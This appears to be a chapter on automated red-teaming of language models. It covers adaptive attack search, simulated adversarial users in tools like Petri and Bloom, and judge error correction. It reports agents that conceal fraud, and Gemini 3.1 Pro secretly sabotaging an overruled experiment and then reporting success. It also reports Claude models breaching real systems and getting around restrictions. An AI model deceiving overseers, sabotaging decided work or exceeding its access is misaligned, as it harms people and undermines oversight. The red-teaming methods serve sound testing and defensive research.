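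One test closely resembles the refund example. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, set up a vending machine in OpenAI's office run by an AI agent that chats with customers, sets prices and orders stock. GPT-Red was given a description of the system and a simulation to practise on. Its three goals were to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, to have the agent order something worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and to cancel another customer's order. It worked out its attack in the simulation and then achieved all three goals on the real machine. An attacker who can build a good copy of the shop's assistant could do nearly all the searching for a working attack where the shop can't see it.

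OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. OpenAI reports that the resulting model, GPT-5.6 Sol, fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, which are attempts to override the developer's instructions from within the chat. But a model trained on one attacker's attacks should do well against that attacker. Wallace and colleagues also tested GPT-5.6 on harder material kept out of training, including GPT-Red's strongest attacks and whole types of task. It resisted between just over half and 89% of these attacks, depending on the set. These results are a better guide to how the model would handle an unfamiliar attacker.

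### Choosing which area to attack

In another test, GPT-Red faced ten data-theft tasks and could choose which to attack next, carrying over what it had learned from the others. Any attacker with several possible targets and a limited budget must likewise choose between continuing in the area where it has had most success and trying one it knows less about.

Statisticians call this a bandit problem, after the "one-armed bandit", an old name for a slot machine. A gambler faces several machines that pay out at different, unknown rates. Testing the poor machines uses up coins that the gambler could have spent on the best one, but a gambler who stops testing too early may settle on the wrong machine. In red-teaming, the machines are risk areas and a payout is a failure of the target.

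Suppose the shop's assistant wrongly refunds another customer's order in 2% of attempts, refunds more than the price paid in 5%, and gives a late refund in 20%. The tester doesn't know these rates and has 300 attempts. Making 100 attempts in each area should produce 2 + 5 + 20 = 27 failures. The tester could instead make 30 attempts in each area and use the other 210 on the area with the most failures. If that area is late refunds, the expected total is 0.6 + 1.5 + 6 + 42, or about 50.

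| | 100 attempts per area | 30 per area, then 210 on the worst |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures | 27 | About 50 |
| Expected attack success rate | 9% | About 17% |
| Chance of seeing no failure on other customers' orders | 13% | 55% |

The last row shows the drawback of steering. The chance that 100 attempts all miss a 2% fault is 0.98¹⁰⁰, about 13%. With 30 attempts it is 0.98³⁰, about 55%, so the tester would more likely than not see no sign that the assistant refunds other people's orders. That fault may well be the most serious of the three, because it lets a thief collect a refund on someone else's purchase. A search that counts every failure equally ignores this difference in severity, but the tester could give it a larger reward for finding more harmful failures.

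The attack success rate nearly doubles even though the assistant is the same in both columns. A steered success rate depends on how the attacker divided its attempts, so it is not an average failure rate, and a better steering method will raise it without any change in the target. Even the 9% is an average only over three equally weighted areas. The tester should report the attempts and failures for each area separately. The shop's owner can get a fair idea of how little the test shows about other customers' orders from "no failures in 30 attempts", but this can't be seen from an overall rate of 17%.

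### A rule for steering

Trying everything 30 times and then committing to one area is a crude plan. About 5% of the time, the area with the 5% failure rate would show at least as many failures in its first 30 attempts as the one with 20%. A bandit method keeps revising its choice as results come in. One common rule, Thompson sampling, draws a random score for every option and picks the highest:

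r̂ₖ ~ N(μₖ, σₖ²), k* = argmaxₖ r̂ₖ

Here μₖ is the current estimate of how well option k works, and σₖ² is the uncertainty of that estimate. The program draws r̂ₖ from a normal distribution with that mean and variance, attacks option k*, and uses the result to update the estimates. A rarely tried option has a large σₖ, so its draw is sometimes high enough for the program to try it again. As results accumulate, σₖ shrinks and the program chooses the better options more often.

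In the shop's case, suppose that after 30 attempts each the estimates are 2% for other customers' orders and 20% for late refunds. The usual formula for the error of a proportion gives σ of about 0.03 and 0.07. The score drawn for the first area would then be the higher one in only about 1 in 100 rounds. The rule can therefore almost stop testing an area after very few attempts, though it never drops one entirely.

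*Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to a much larger set of options. It starts with about 50,000 harmful requests and 13,000 jailbreak tactics that other researchers collected. Each option combines a request with one or more tactics, and using two tactics gives over 8 trillion combinations.

There are too many combinations to try them all, so in each round the program picks 500 at random and a small neural network scores them by the rule above. An attacker model turns the highest-scoring combination into a prompt, the target answers, and a judge's verdict is fed back to the network. The network uses numerical representations that are close together for texts with similar meanings, so one success also raises the scores of similar, untried combinations. The program never reuses a combination that has worked.

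The team tested a cautious and an aggressive version against random choice. The two versions differ in a setting that scales σₖ². The aggressive version's scores are less random, so it sticks more closely to what has worked. The table gives the results of 10,000 attempts by each method on Llama-3-70B.

| Steering | Success rate | Successful attacks | Different requests among them | Average similarity of requests |
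|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random choice) | 8.8% | 876 | 864 | 0.146 |
| Cautious | 15.5% | 1,552 | 1,321 | 0.152 |
| Aggressive | 45.0% | 4,500 | 1,052 | 0.240 |

The cautious version finds more failures than random choice, on more kinds of request, and the failures are hardly more alike. The aggressive version finds almost three times as many failures as the cautious one, but from fewer different requests, which also resemble each other more. It used about 2,900 different tactics, so it mostly found new ways to disguise the same requests. A developer collecting examples to repair one known weakness might prefer the aggressive version, but the cautious one is clearly better for surveying the model's weaknesses.

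The three success rates show that the effect in the hypothetical refund example also occurs with real models. With the same target and judge, the rate rose from 8.8% to 45% because the program chose its attempts differently.

### Steering the method and keeping the areas fixed

AutoRedTeamer, a system from Zhou and colleagues, steers mainly by choosing which attack method to use. One of its agents searches for recent papers on jailbreaks and writes code for the methods that look promising. A new method normally joins the system's attack library once it succeeds in at least 30% of trial cases. In the study, the library began with four human-devised attacks, and the agent added eight.

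A second agent runs the tests and keeps a memory of past test cases, the attacks used on each, and the success rate and cost of every attack and combination. For each new case, the agent looks up similar ones and picks an attack or combination, sometimes a rarely used one to learn more about it. As in a bandit problem, the agent has to balance using what has worked against trying what is less known, but here a language model makes the choice by reading the record, without a formula for the uncertainty.

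Zhou and colleagues report a success rate of 69% against GPT-4o with the memory and 43% without it. When the system picked its attacks at random, the rate fell to 12%.

AIR-Bench is a static test with human-curated prompts covering 314 categories of risk drawn from government regulations and company policies. AutoRedTeamer received only the category names and wrote its own test cases for each. Its success rate against Llama-3-8B was 90%, compared with 21% for the AIR-Bench prompts.

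The difference reflects more than adaptivity, because AutoRedTeamer used different prompts and could revise them over many rounds, while the AIR-Bench prompts are fixed. Its success rate rose over the rounds. Still, a developer who had seen only the 21% would have badly underestimated what a persistent attacker could get from the model. AutoRedTeamer also had to write cases for every category, so it couldn't neglect the resistant ones as an unconstrained bandit can. The shop could similarly set a minimum number of attempts for each kind of refund and let the program choose only how to make them.

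A search over a fixed list of areas can still narrow within each one. Zhou and colleagues warn that their system may find quirks of one model that have little relevance to other models or to real use.

### Keeping the search from narrowing

In 2022, an attacker trained by Perez and his colleagues became repetitive, with most of its questions including the word "invisible". Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) observed in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming* that earlier methods usually achieved either variety or a high success rate, but not both. They first generated a varied set of goals, then trained an attacker to pursue whichever goal it was given, with an extra reward for attacks unlike its earlier ones.

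Training still tends to narrow the attacker's range of strategies. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that AdvGRPO settled on a small set of framings for its attacks. They tried two techniques for keeping a model's word choices varied. One helped slightly but was hard to tune, and the other didn't change the dominant strategy. Because an attacker can vary its wording while keeping the same framing, the researchers suggest rewarding new strategies instead.

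The attacker's narrowness can carry over to a model trained against it. Training a small target alongside AdvGRPO cut the target's failure rate on one standard test set from 18.8% to 4.7%, but only from 39.3% to 24.0% on a collection of role-play jailbreaks from the internet, which were less like what the attacker wrote.

The same limit appears when the goals change. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues, 2026) trained an attacker on goals taken from garak. Its success rate rose from 34% to 85% on those goals, but only from 21% to 29% on goals it hadn't trained on. Adding a reward for variety sometimes improved both the variety and the success rate on new goals, but it also made training unstable, and some runs collapsed and produced very poor attackers.

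Wallace and colleagues had more success when they increased the number of targets. In early runs with a single target, GPT-Red's attacks often narrowed to one type. With many targets, each resistant to different attacks, GPT-Red could do better by first probing a target to find its particular weakness. In one experiment with nine targets, an attack that worked on one often failed on the others, which suggests that GPT-Red had learned to tell them apart.

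Quality-diversity search builds variety directly into how it records results. The program keeps a grid and stores the best attack found for each cell, rather than ranking all attacks together. A new attack competes only with the one already in its cell, so a strong late-refund attack can't replace a weaker one on another customer's order. Rainbow Teaming (Samvelyan et al., 2024) made the idea well known in red-teaming. Its grid had categories of risk along one side and styles of attack along the other, and a model rewrote existing prompts to fill or improve the cells.

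Rainbow Teaming breaks models less often than newer methods do. In the comparison by Zhou and colleagues, it succeeded on 18% of goals against Llama-3.1-70B, while AutoRedTeamer succeeded on 82%. Zymet and colleagues list it at 24% against Llama-3-70B and their own method at 93%, with up to 150 attempts per goal. But both comparisons measure only how many goals on a fixed list the attacker achieves, not how well it spreads attacks over many areas, which is the purpose of Rainbow Teaming's grid.

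The evolutionary search that Nasr and colleagues ran against the 12 defences still uses this kind of grid, keeping its best candidates sorted by length and by how much they differ from each other. They found that the grid worked better than a plain pool in a few settings, but they doubt that the choice matters much for the success rate.

For the shop, the rows could be the three kinds of forbidden refund and the columns the ways a customer might argue for one, such as claiming a manager's approval or disputing the purchase date. A cell that stayed empty after many attempts would be informative, because the program would have tried to fill it. But the program fills only the cells that someone has defined, so this grid would not show a failure such as the assistant inventing a 90-day return window without issuing a refund.

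## Simulated adversarial users: how a model plays a whole conversation

A simulated user might uncover the invented return window even though nobody had planned a test for it. A customer arguing about broken headphones will probably ask how long the return window is and who can make exceptions, and the assistant can get either answer wrong. The tester needs a model to play the customer and a believable shop for the assistant to work in.

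### Building the conversation

Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, builds both from a short description. It uses three models, which Anthropic calls the auditor, the target and the judge. The auditor is the attacker. It plays the customer, writes the target's instructions and makes up what the target's tools return.

The tester starts by describing the persona, goal and situation in a seed instruction, which can be a single paragraph of plain English. For the shop, it might describe the customer with the broken headphones, who is friendly, wants a full refund and will claim that an employee promised one. The tester also specifies in the seed what the auditor should look for, such as a forbidden refund or a promise that the policy doesn't support.

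The auditor plans how to act out the seed and supplies the details the seed leaves out. It writes a system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model before a conversation starts, and defines tools for looking up orders and issuing refunds. Then it sends the customer's first message. If the assistant looks up the order, the auditor invents the record, say a $120 pair of headphones delivered 44 days ago. The assistant sees the messages and records but not the auditor's plan. After each reply, the auditor decides what the customer will say next.

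The conversation ends when the auditor stops it or the turns run out. The default limit in the current version is 30 turns, according to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* documentation. A judge model then reads the transcript and scores it from 1 to 10 on up to 38 built-in dimensions, such as whether the target flattered the user or did something dangerous. The judge cites the messages that support each score.

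Petri's auditor can also roll the conversation back to an earlier point and continue differently, which no real customer can do. The target keeps no trace of the deleted part. If the assistant refuses when the customer mentions the employee's promise, the auditor can go back one step and have the customer ask for a goodwill payment instead. This brings part of an adaptive attack into the simulated conversation. If three independent approaches each have a 20% chance of working, at least one would work about 49% of the time, but a reader who sees only the final branch would find just one attempt. Rollback helps testers find out whether any approach works, but those who want to know how often a single conversation goes wrong should switch it off, which Petri allows.

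At launch, Anthropic ran 111 seed scenarios on 14 models. The scenarios covered deception, flattery, resistance to shutdown and several other behaviours. Anthropic considered this too few to explore many unusual failures, but thought a single clear failure was worth investigating whatever the averages were.

### Petri's second and third versions

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. To make tests harder to recognise, Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (January 2026) added a classifier that checks each of the auditor's moves before the target sees it and asks the auditor to rewrite any that seem implausible. Anthropic also revised the seeds. The auditor had often filled gaps in vague seeds with unlikely details, so the new versions supply specific names and places. They also omit statements that nobody is watching and make the opportunities to misbehave appear later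 and less obviously. With both changes, the rate at which Claude models voiced suspicion of being tested fell by a median of 47%.

With the greater subtlety, several models took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative, but the developers read the transcripts and found that some targets had overlooked the opportunity. If a target never opens the incriminating email, the test can't show how it would act after reading it.

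Version 2.0 also added 70 seeds, for a total of 181. Two auditors each ran every seed on each target, and three judges scored every transcript, which gave 1,086 sets of scores per target. The averages are useful mainly for comparing models, because any given failure can come up in only a minority of the seeds. If 10 of the 181 seeds gave the target a chance to cover up a mistake and it did so every time, the overall rate would be only 5.5%.

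Anthropic handed Petri over to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that develops AI evaluations, with version 3.0 in May 2026 to keep Petri independent of any AI company. The new version splits the auditor and target into separate components, so testers can modify one without changing the other. It also has an add-on, Dish, for testing a model inside the software that its users run.

Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* explains how an auditor model can test three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. The target gets the agent's real system prompt and tool definitions, so the auditor no longer has to invent them. But the auditor usually intercepts the target's tool calls and makes up the results. Only tools for planning and bookkeeping run. Anthropic had earlier given the auditor a library of real system prompts, tool definitions and code to build its scenarios from.

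The shop could apply the same principle to its own assistant by keeping the instructions and tools it already uses with customers and simulating only the order records and refunds. It would then learn much more about its assistant from a failure than it would if the auditor had made up the system prompt.

### Bloom: many situations for one behaviour

Bloom, a companion tool to Petri from December 2025, generates many situations in which one chosen behaviour might occur, whereas Petri looks for many kinds of misbehaviour in a given situation. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes four stages. A model first works out from the tester's description what the behaviour is and how it might appear. It then writes the scenarios, each with a user, a system prompt and an environment. Next, it plays the user and the tools until the target shows the behaviour or the turns run out. Finally,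 a judge scores each conversation from 1 to 10, and the main result is the share of conversations that score 7 or more.

Bloom measures how often a behaviour occurs, so it has no rollback. Gupta and colleagues tested 16 models for four behaviours, with three sets of 100 conversations for each pairing of model and behaviour, or 19,200 in all. In the shop example, Petri might find one conversation in which the assistant invents a return window. Bloom could then write 100 situations in which customers ask about returns and count how often the assistant invents a return window. The resulting rate would apply to those 100 situations, which may not match the mix of questions that customers ask.

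To check that Bloom measures what it should, the researchers instructed Claude models to show ten quirks and compared them with the same models without the instructions. Bloom distinguished the two versions for nine of the quirks. The exception was self-promotion, which the unmodified model showed about as often as the instructed one.

The results depended heavily on which model played the user. One quirk was to become more and more cheerful as the conversation went on. When Claude Opus 4.1 played the user, the altered model scored about 6 points higher than the original on this quirk. When GPT-5 played the user in the same scenarios, the gap was only 1 point. If the shop changed the model that played the customer between two tests, a drop in failures could come from a less effective customer rather than a better assistant.

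### Changing one part at a time

A tester who writes persona, goal and situation into one paragraph can't easily tell which of them caused a failure. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) therefore keep the parts separate in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, where they needed a large variety of conversations to train a detector of hacking requests. Their system first fixes the user's objective and the target's environment. It can then vary the user's persona and adversarial strength, the length of the conversation, and the target model and its software. The same division would work for the refund assistant.

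| Part | One setting | Another setting |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Late refund | Refund on another customer's order |
| Environment | Order lookup works | Order lookup returns an error |
| Persona | Confused first-time buyer | Impatient regular customer |
| Adversarial strength | Accepts the first refusal | Invents evidence and keeps arguing |
| Length | Up to 5 turns | Up to 30 turns |

With only two settings for each of the five parts, there are already 32 combinations. To learn whether longer conversations are riskier, the shop would compare 5-turn conversations with 30-turn ones and keep the other four parts the same. The retail test by Hashemi Rad and colleagues doesn't allow this kind of comparison, because they gave their better-prepared customer a story, a persona and tactics all at once.

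In Petri's first case study, some models working as agents in fictional companies reported apparent wrongdoing to outsiders without being asked. Anthropic then removed one element of the story at a time. Removing the instructions that gave the model freedom to act generally reduced reporting the most, and models also reported less often when the company's leaders were not involved. Some models even tried to report a company for dumping clean water into the ocean. Anthropic suspects that they were following a familiar plot more than weighing the harm, which is a risk in any scenario that reads like a story.

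Alfano and colleagues also compared their attacker with PAIR, which rewrites a request in a single chain. Their attacker can hold a conversation, go back to an earlier point and alter the results of some tools. It achieved half of 100 harmful hacking objectives with a budget of 30 queries per objective, while PAIR needed 131 to achieve half. With 256 queries per objective, it achieved 84% and PAIR 54%. Because the attacker could retry from any point, these figures measure the success of a search, not what one user would achieve in one conversation.

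### What a conversation can reach

Some failures appear only when a user builds up to them gradually. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) used Petri to play Marcus, the founder of a startup that is closing down. Marcus asked GPT-5.5, working as an agent on his laptop, to tell 11 investors that there was $180,000 to distribute. The agent sent the notices, then read files showing a $35,000 transfer to Marcus himself. When an investor questioned the total, the agent drafted a reply that left out the transfer. When Marcus called the entry for the transfer outdated, the agent removed it from the accounts. It refused only when he asked it to rewrite the minutes of a board meeting.

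Each of Marcus's requests was an ordinary office task, and the agent had to combine them with what it had read to see the fraud. It would probably have refused if a fixed scan had opened with "help me hide $35,000 from my investors". The result varied between runs. In one, GPT-5.5 refused to send the notice. In another, it sent the notice, found stronger evidence, and warned the investors after Marcus had told it to stop.

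Models can also fail when nobody makes a harmful request. In a second scenario, the target was a research agent at an AI company, and the project's leader had overruled the agent's objection to an experiment. Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced a file so that the experiment would have no effect, then reported a successful run. It interfered in 19 of 20 runs, 11 times in secret. Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly once, and the other ten models never did, though most sometimes interfered openly.

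The behaviour recurs in Gemini 3.1 Pro, but these numbers are a poor basis for ranking the models. By the formula that Lynch and colleagues use for their error bars, 11 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate between about 34% and 74%, and none out of 20 with a rate of up to about 16%. The researchers had also developed the scenario largely by trying it on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so other models might have shown the behaviour in a different version. Gemini also remarked in 12 of the 20 runs that it might be in a test, although it secretly sabotaged the experiment at about the same rate in the other eight.

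Relationships also take time to develop. One of the quirks in Bloom's validation was forming an emotional bond with the user. A single warm reply is usually harmless, but the problem appears when the model keeps encouraging a lonely person to depend on it. Bloom's test for encouraging delusions runs for five turns, with users who believe, for example, that they communicate telepathically with a pet. A model can answer sensibly at first and go along with the belief later.

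More turns don't always produce more failures, however. In *ADVERSA*, Owiredu-Ashley, Dong and colleagues had an attacker press three leading models for up to ten rounds in each of 15 conversations. The attacker succeeded in four conversations, three in the first round and one in the second. In the rest, the models moved towards firmer refusals. Fifteen conversations are too few to settle whether persistence helps an attacker, especially as this one had learned from single messages and was poor at long conversations. Gupta and colleagues found a similar pattern when they asked models to judge work that included the models' own. The models favoured themselves less often in longer conversations, which gave them a chance to take back a biased first answer.

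### How the simulation breaks down

Most models have had safety training, which can stop them from playing the attacker. Owiredu-Ashley and colleagues report that ordinary models refuse about 85% of requests to write attacks. If the tester doesn't notice these refusals, they make the target look safe. For example, if an attacker refuses 85% of the time and its remaining attempts work 40% of the time, the measured success rate is 0.15 × 40%, or 6%.

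The researchers trained their own attacker not to refuse, but it still did so three times, always while talking to Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each refusal used up one of its ten rounds, so Gemini faced slightly fewer real attacks. The attacker succeeded in one of five conversations with Gemini and two of five with Claude Opus 4.6, a difference of a single conversation. Bloom tries to prevent such refusals by reminding the simulating model at each stage what the test is for. Testers should still count the attacker's refusals separately from the target's.

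An attacker model can also drift from its objective during a long conversation. In trial runs of 30 rounds, the attacker in *ADVERSA* gradually took on the target's polite tone, and by rounds 20 to 30 it was thanking the target for its thoughtful insights. The target passed those rounds without facing an attack. Owiredu-Ashley and colleagues attribute the drift to training the attacker on single messages. They cut the conversations to ten rounds and told the attacker to stick to its objective, which reduced the drift but didn't end it. They think the proper remedy is to train on whole conversations in which the attacker keeps pursuing its goal.

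The shop might find that its headphone customer accepts an apology and says goodbye after three turns. A real customer might do that too, so it isn't necessarily a fault in the simulation. But if the seed called for a determined customer, the conversation hasn't tested what it was meant to, and the shop should discard it or report it separately.

A model that invents its own situations may also reuse the same few plots. Bloom has a setting that controls how many plots are distinct. At 0.2, a set of 50 conversations has only ten plots, each in five versions. Gupta and colleagues found that some plots nearly always produce the behaviour and others nearly never do, so testers learn less from 50 conversations built on ten plots than from 50 with separate plots. The plots also depend on which model writes them. When the researchers had different models write political questions, GPT-5's were mostly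 neutral, while Grok 4 wrote more questions with a Democratic slant than any other model did.

Details of the simulation can also reveal to the model that it is being tested. A customer may behave oddly, a tool may return contradictory results, or the evidence of wrongdoing may be too conveniently placed in the first folder. *Petri 2.0* treats these clues as avoidable but accepts that others are inherent in what is being tested. For example, an auditor testing how a model uses unusual authority has to give it that authority, which may look suspicious. The refund assistant is easier to test without raising suspicion because customers often ask shops for late refunds.

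### Real accidents and simulated tools

In 2026, several tests affected real people and companies. A September assessment by Anthropic covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems during hacking exercises. The models were told they had no internet connection, but a misconfiguration had left one open. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the main public repository for Python software, and 15 systems installed it. The model then used credentials from one of those systems to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target.

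Specific names make a Petri scenario more believable, but they could also belong to real people, and the target may contact those people if its tools work.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes another case, in which Britain's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access during a test. The model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. The institute no longer enables internet access by default in such tests.

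Milder incidents later occurred outside hacking exercises. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases where Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website or got around a restriction to reach data. Anthropic judged the impact minimal but cut live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026). It had already added a classifier that stops a test when a model unexpectedly reaches the internet, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

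If the auditor makes up every tool result, the target can't refund real money or email a real customer, but the test is less realistic. Alfano and colleagues found that simulated tools can contradict earlier events in long sessions. In the shop's case, the headphones might cost $120 in the fifth turn and $95 in the twentieth. A program could still detect a call to the refund tool, but it would have no reliable order record to check the amount against.

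Simulation also does not show what the target would do if it believed the consequences were real. Anthropic tested newer models in a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took a severely harmful action about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the result means for real systems.

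A tester can also run real software in isolation. In some of Alfano and colleagues' environments, the target's commands run inside a sealed-off container. The shop could build a copy of its order system with invented customers and no connection to its payment provider or email. This would take more work than describing an order system in a paragraph, but the records would stay consistent however long the customer argued, and a program could check the database afterwards for a forbidden refund.

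## How a failure is recognised, and how often the judge is wrong

The four kinds of judge are a program that checks the database, a rule that searches replies for certain strings, a model with a rubric (written criteria for what counts as a failure), and a person.

### Four kinds of judge

String rules are most common in fixed scans, because the tester knows every prompt beforehand and can write a rule for each one. The rules can label thousands of replies with very little computation, but they ignore context. *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (Brokman, Hofman and colleagues, 2024) compared garak with three other scanners, Giskard, PyRIT and CyberSecEval, and checked their verdicts against more than 1,000 replies labelled by hand. One rule treated the word "unethical" as a sign of refusal, so it passed a reply in which the target said it was willing to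 produce unethical content. In the worst case, garak's error rate in detecting successful attacks was 37%.

That was an early version of garak. Its *Detector Quality Metrics* now describes a report of each detector's precision (the share of flagged replies that are failures) and recall (the share of failures that it flags).

A model with a rubric can take context into account and can grade a reply instead of just passing or failing it. Adaptive attacks usually need these grades to guide their search. Simulated users need a judge that can handle unexpected replies, since nobody can know in advance what the target will say late in a conversation. Brokman and colleagues found that the scanners using model judges were the most reliable, though they also made mistakes. In one case, the target gave both a refusal and a harmful answer, as the attacker had asked. The judge identified the harmful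 part but classified the reply as safe because it contained a refusal.

Some judging models are classifiers trained only for this job, and others are general chat models. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) tested both kinds on 596 replies, 45% of which people had already labelled harmful. The last column of the table is calculated from Gao's precision and recall figures.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | Resulting attack success rate |
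|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 83.5% | 97.4% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.0% | 64.8% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0% | 17.4% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88.9% | 5.9% | 3% |

The three chat models are small, and Gao didn't tune their rubric, so a stronger judge would probably miss fewer failures. The classifier also had an advantage, because the replies came from the set that HarmBench's developers made to validate it.

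A program that checks the application's state suits any target that keeps records, whichever tier produces the test. But someone has to specify the correct outcome for every case, and the result doesn't show where in the conversation the assistant went wrong.

Testers measure the other judges against human labels. People are too slow to read everything, so they usually label only a sample. They also miss defects. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, had two people independently review 80 conversations with an ordering assistant. One found defects in 15 and the other in 9. In seven of the eight conversations where they disagreed, one of them had missed a real defect.

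### The same replies under two judges

A scanner's choice of judge can matter as much as its choice of target. Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *When Scanners Lie*, used garak 0.13.2 to scan Mistral-Small, Command A and GPT-5-mini. They ran 25 attack categories three times on each model, with up to 100 prompts per category, and collected about 23,000 replies. Fixed rules make up 82% of the detectors in that version. The researchers then gave the same replies to a second judge, Grok 4.1 with a general rubric, and measured how often the two verdicts differed:

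D = (1/N) × Σ 1{E₁(xᵢ, yᵢ) ≠ E₂(xᵢ, yᵢ)}

Here E₁ and E₂ are the two judges, xᵢ is a prompt, yᵢ is the target's reply, and N is the number of replies. The term after the sum sign is 1 when the verdicts differ and 0 when they match.

The judges disagreed on more than 5% of replies in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half of replies in six. Disagreement rates ranged from 1.3% to 97%.

Disagreement between the judges doesn't show which one is right, so Erez and colleagues added a third model, GPT-5.2, as a verifier. It worked through several checks before each verdict and did not see the other judges' labels. In the 22 unstable categories, garak's detectors agreed with the verifier on 72% of replies and Grok agreed on 89%. The researchers report this difference as a rise in accuracy. The gain comes from replacing the detectors with Grok, and the verifier was used only to measure it.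 The verifier matched a person's labels on 93% of a sample of 200 replies.

The comparison may overstate Grok's accuracy, because the verifier was also a language model with a general rubric, whereas some of garak's rules may define failure differently. In "Misleading", the category with 97% disagreement, garak's detectors matched the verifier on only 2% of replies. Random errors would not be so consistent, so the detectors and the verifier were probably measuring different things. In another category, "Topic", no judge matched the verifier on more than 63% of replies. Erez and colleagues suggest that when every judge scores low, the definition of success may be ambiguous.

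They also estimated that the choice of judge could move a reported success rate by up to 33 points in either direction. The margin for each category is the share of replies on which Grok and the verifier disagreed. This is an upper limit, because errors in opposite directions cancel out in a success rate.

Garak's own rule-based detectors did better than Grok in four of the 22 categories. Accuracy peaked at 89.9% when the researchers had replaced 17 detectors with the model, and fell slightly when they replaced the rest. The few most useful replacements raised accuracy from 72% to 81.9% for an extra $0.15 per scan. The shop could use the same approach on its 300 refund requests by running two judges and reading the replies on which they differ.

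### Correcting for a judge's known errors

If the shop knows how often its judge is wrong, it can correct the failure rate. It needs the judge's sensitivity, which is another name for recall, and its specificity, the share of acceptable conversations that it passes. The judge's observed rate is then a mixture of real failures and false alarms:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

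Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction for screening tests in 1978, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply it to judging models in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives an equivalent form, which subtracts the false-alarm rate from the observed rate and divides the result by the sensitivity minus the false-alarm rate.

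Suppose the judge flags 10% of 1,000 conversations with the refund assistant, and has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.93. Then

true rate = (0.10 + 0.93 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.93 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.83 ≈ 3.6%

About 36 of the 1,000 conversations are real failures, and the judge flags about 32 of them. It also wrongly flags 7% of the 964 acceptable conversations, or about 68, for a total of 100 flags.

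False alarms matter more as failures become rarer, because the judge has more acceptable conversations to flag by mistake and fewer real failures to catch. The table shows the results the same judge would give at different true failure rates.

| True failure rate | Rate the judge reports | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40.2% | 90% |
| 10% | 15.3% | 59% |
| 3.6% | 10.0% | 32% |
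| 1% | 7.8% | 11% |
| 0% | 7.0% | 0% |

At a true failure rate of 40%, the false alarms happen to offset the missed failures. An assistant that never fails would still have a reported failure rate of 7%. If the developers reduced the true rate from 3.6% to 1%, the reported rate would fall only from 10% to 7.8%, and the shop might conclude that the work had achieved little.

The correction depends heavily on the accuracy of the two figures. Suppose the shop estimated the specificity from 100 acceptable conversations, of which the judge passed 93. The real specificity could plausibly be between 86% and 97%, which puts the corrected failure rate between zero and about 8%. Lee and colleagues provide a confidence interval that accounts for this uncertainty and a method for deciding which kind of conversation to label more of. When failures are rare, the specificity matters most, so most of the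 labelling should go into acceptable conversations.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to only slightly more than 1. If they were 0.55 and 0.50, a one-point error in the observed rate would move the corrected rate by 20 points. The shop also can't assume that the judge's sensitivity and specificity on one version of its assistant apply to the next, because the new version's replies may be harder for the judge to assess.

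Papers sometimes report the judge's errors but understate their effect. *ATTCK-R* (2026), which presents a multi-turn attack, reports that its judge has a false-alarm rate of about 12% and a miss rate of about 15%, based on 300 conversations. The paper gives an error margin of about 2.5 points for its success rates. By the formula above, judge errors of that size keep the measured success rate within 2.5 points of the true rate only if the true rate is between about 35% and 54%. At a true rate of 90%, the measured rate would be about 78%.

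### Attacks that fool the judge

A judge's error rate on ordinary replies may not hold for the replies that an adaptive attack selects, because the attack keeps whatever scores well, and a harmless reply that the judge mistakes for a failure can score as well as a real one. Even a low error rate can produce false alarms over many tries. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 100 harmless replies is 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

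In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) ran five attack methods on four open-weight models and had people label 6,642 of the replies that an automated judge had flagged as harmful. By the paper's counts, people considered only 1,437 of these harmful (the percentages printed beside the counts are swapped). In one comparison, Best-of-N, which sends up to 10,000 slightly altered copies of a request, had the highest success rate of all the methods, but the lowest once the researchers multiplied each rate by the judge's precision. In the attacks that refine their prompts step by step, the replies did not become consistently more harmful as the search went on.

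Four other judges did little better than chance on a selection of these replies that was half harmful and half harmless. One of them, the HarmBench classifier, was right on 90% of the replies in Gao's test. The results are compatible because Schwinn and colleagues had left out the replies that their first judge rated harmless, including most of the plain refusals. But a tester who searches hard for failures ends up with a similar collection of doubtful cases.

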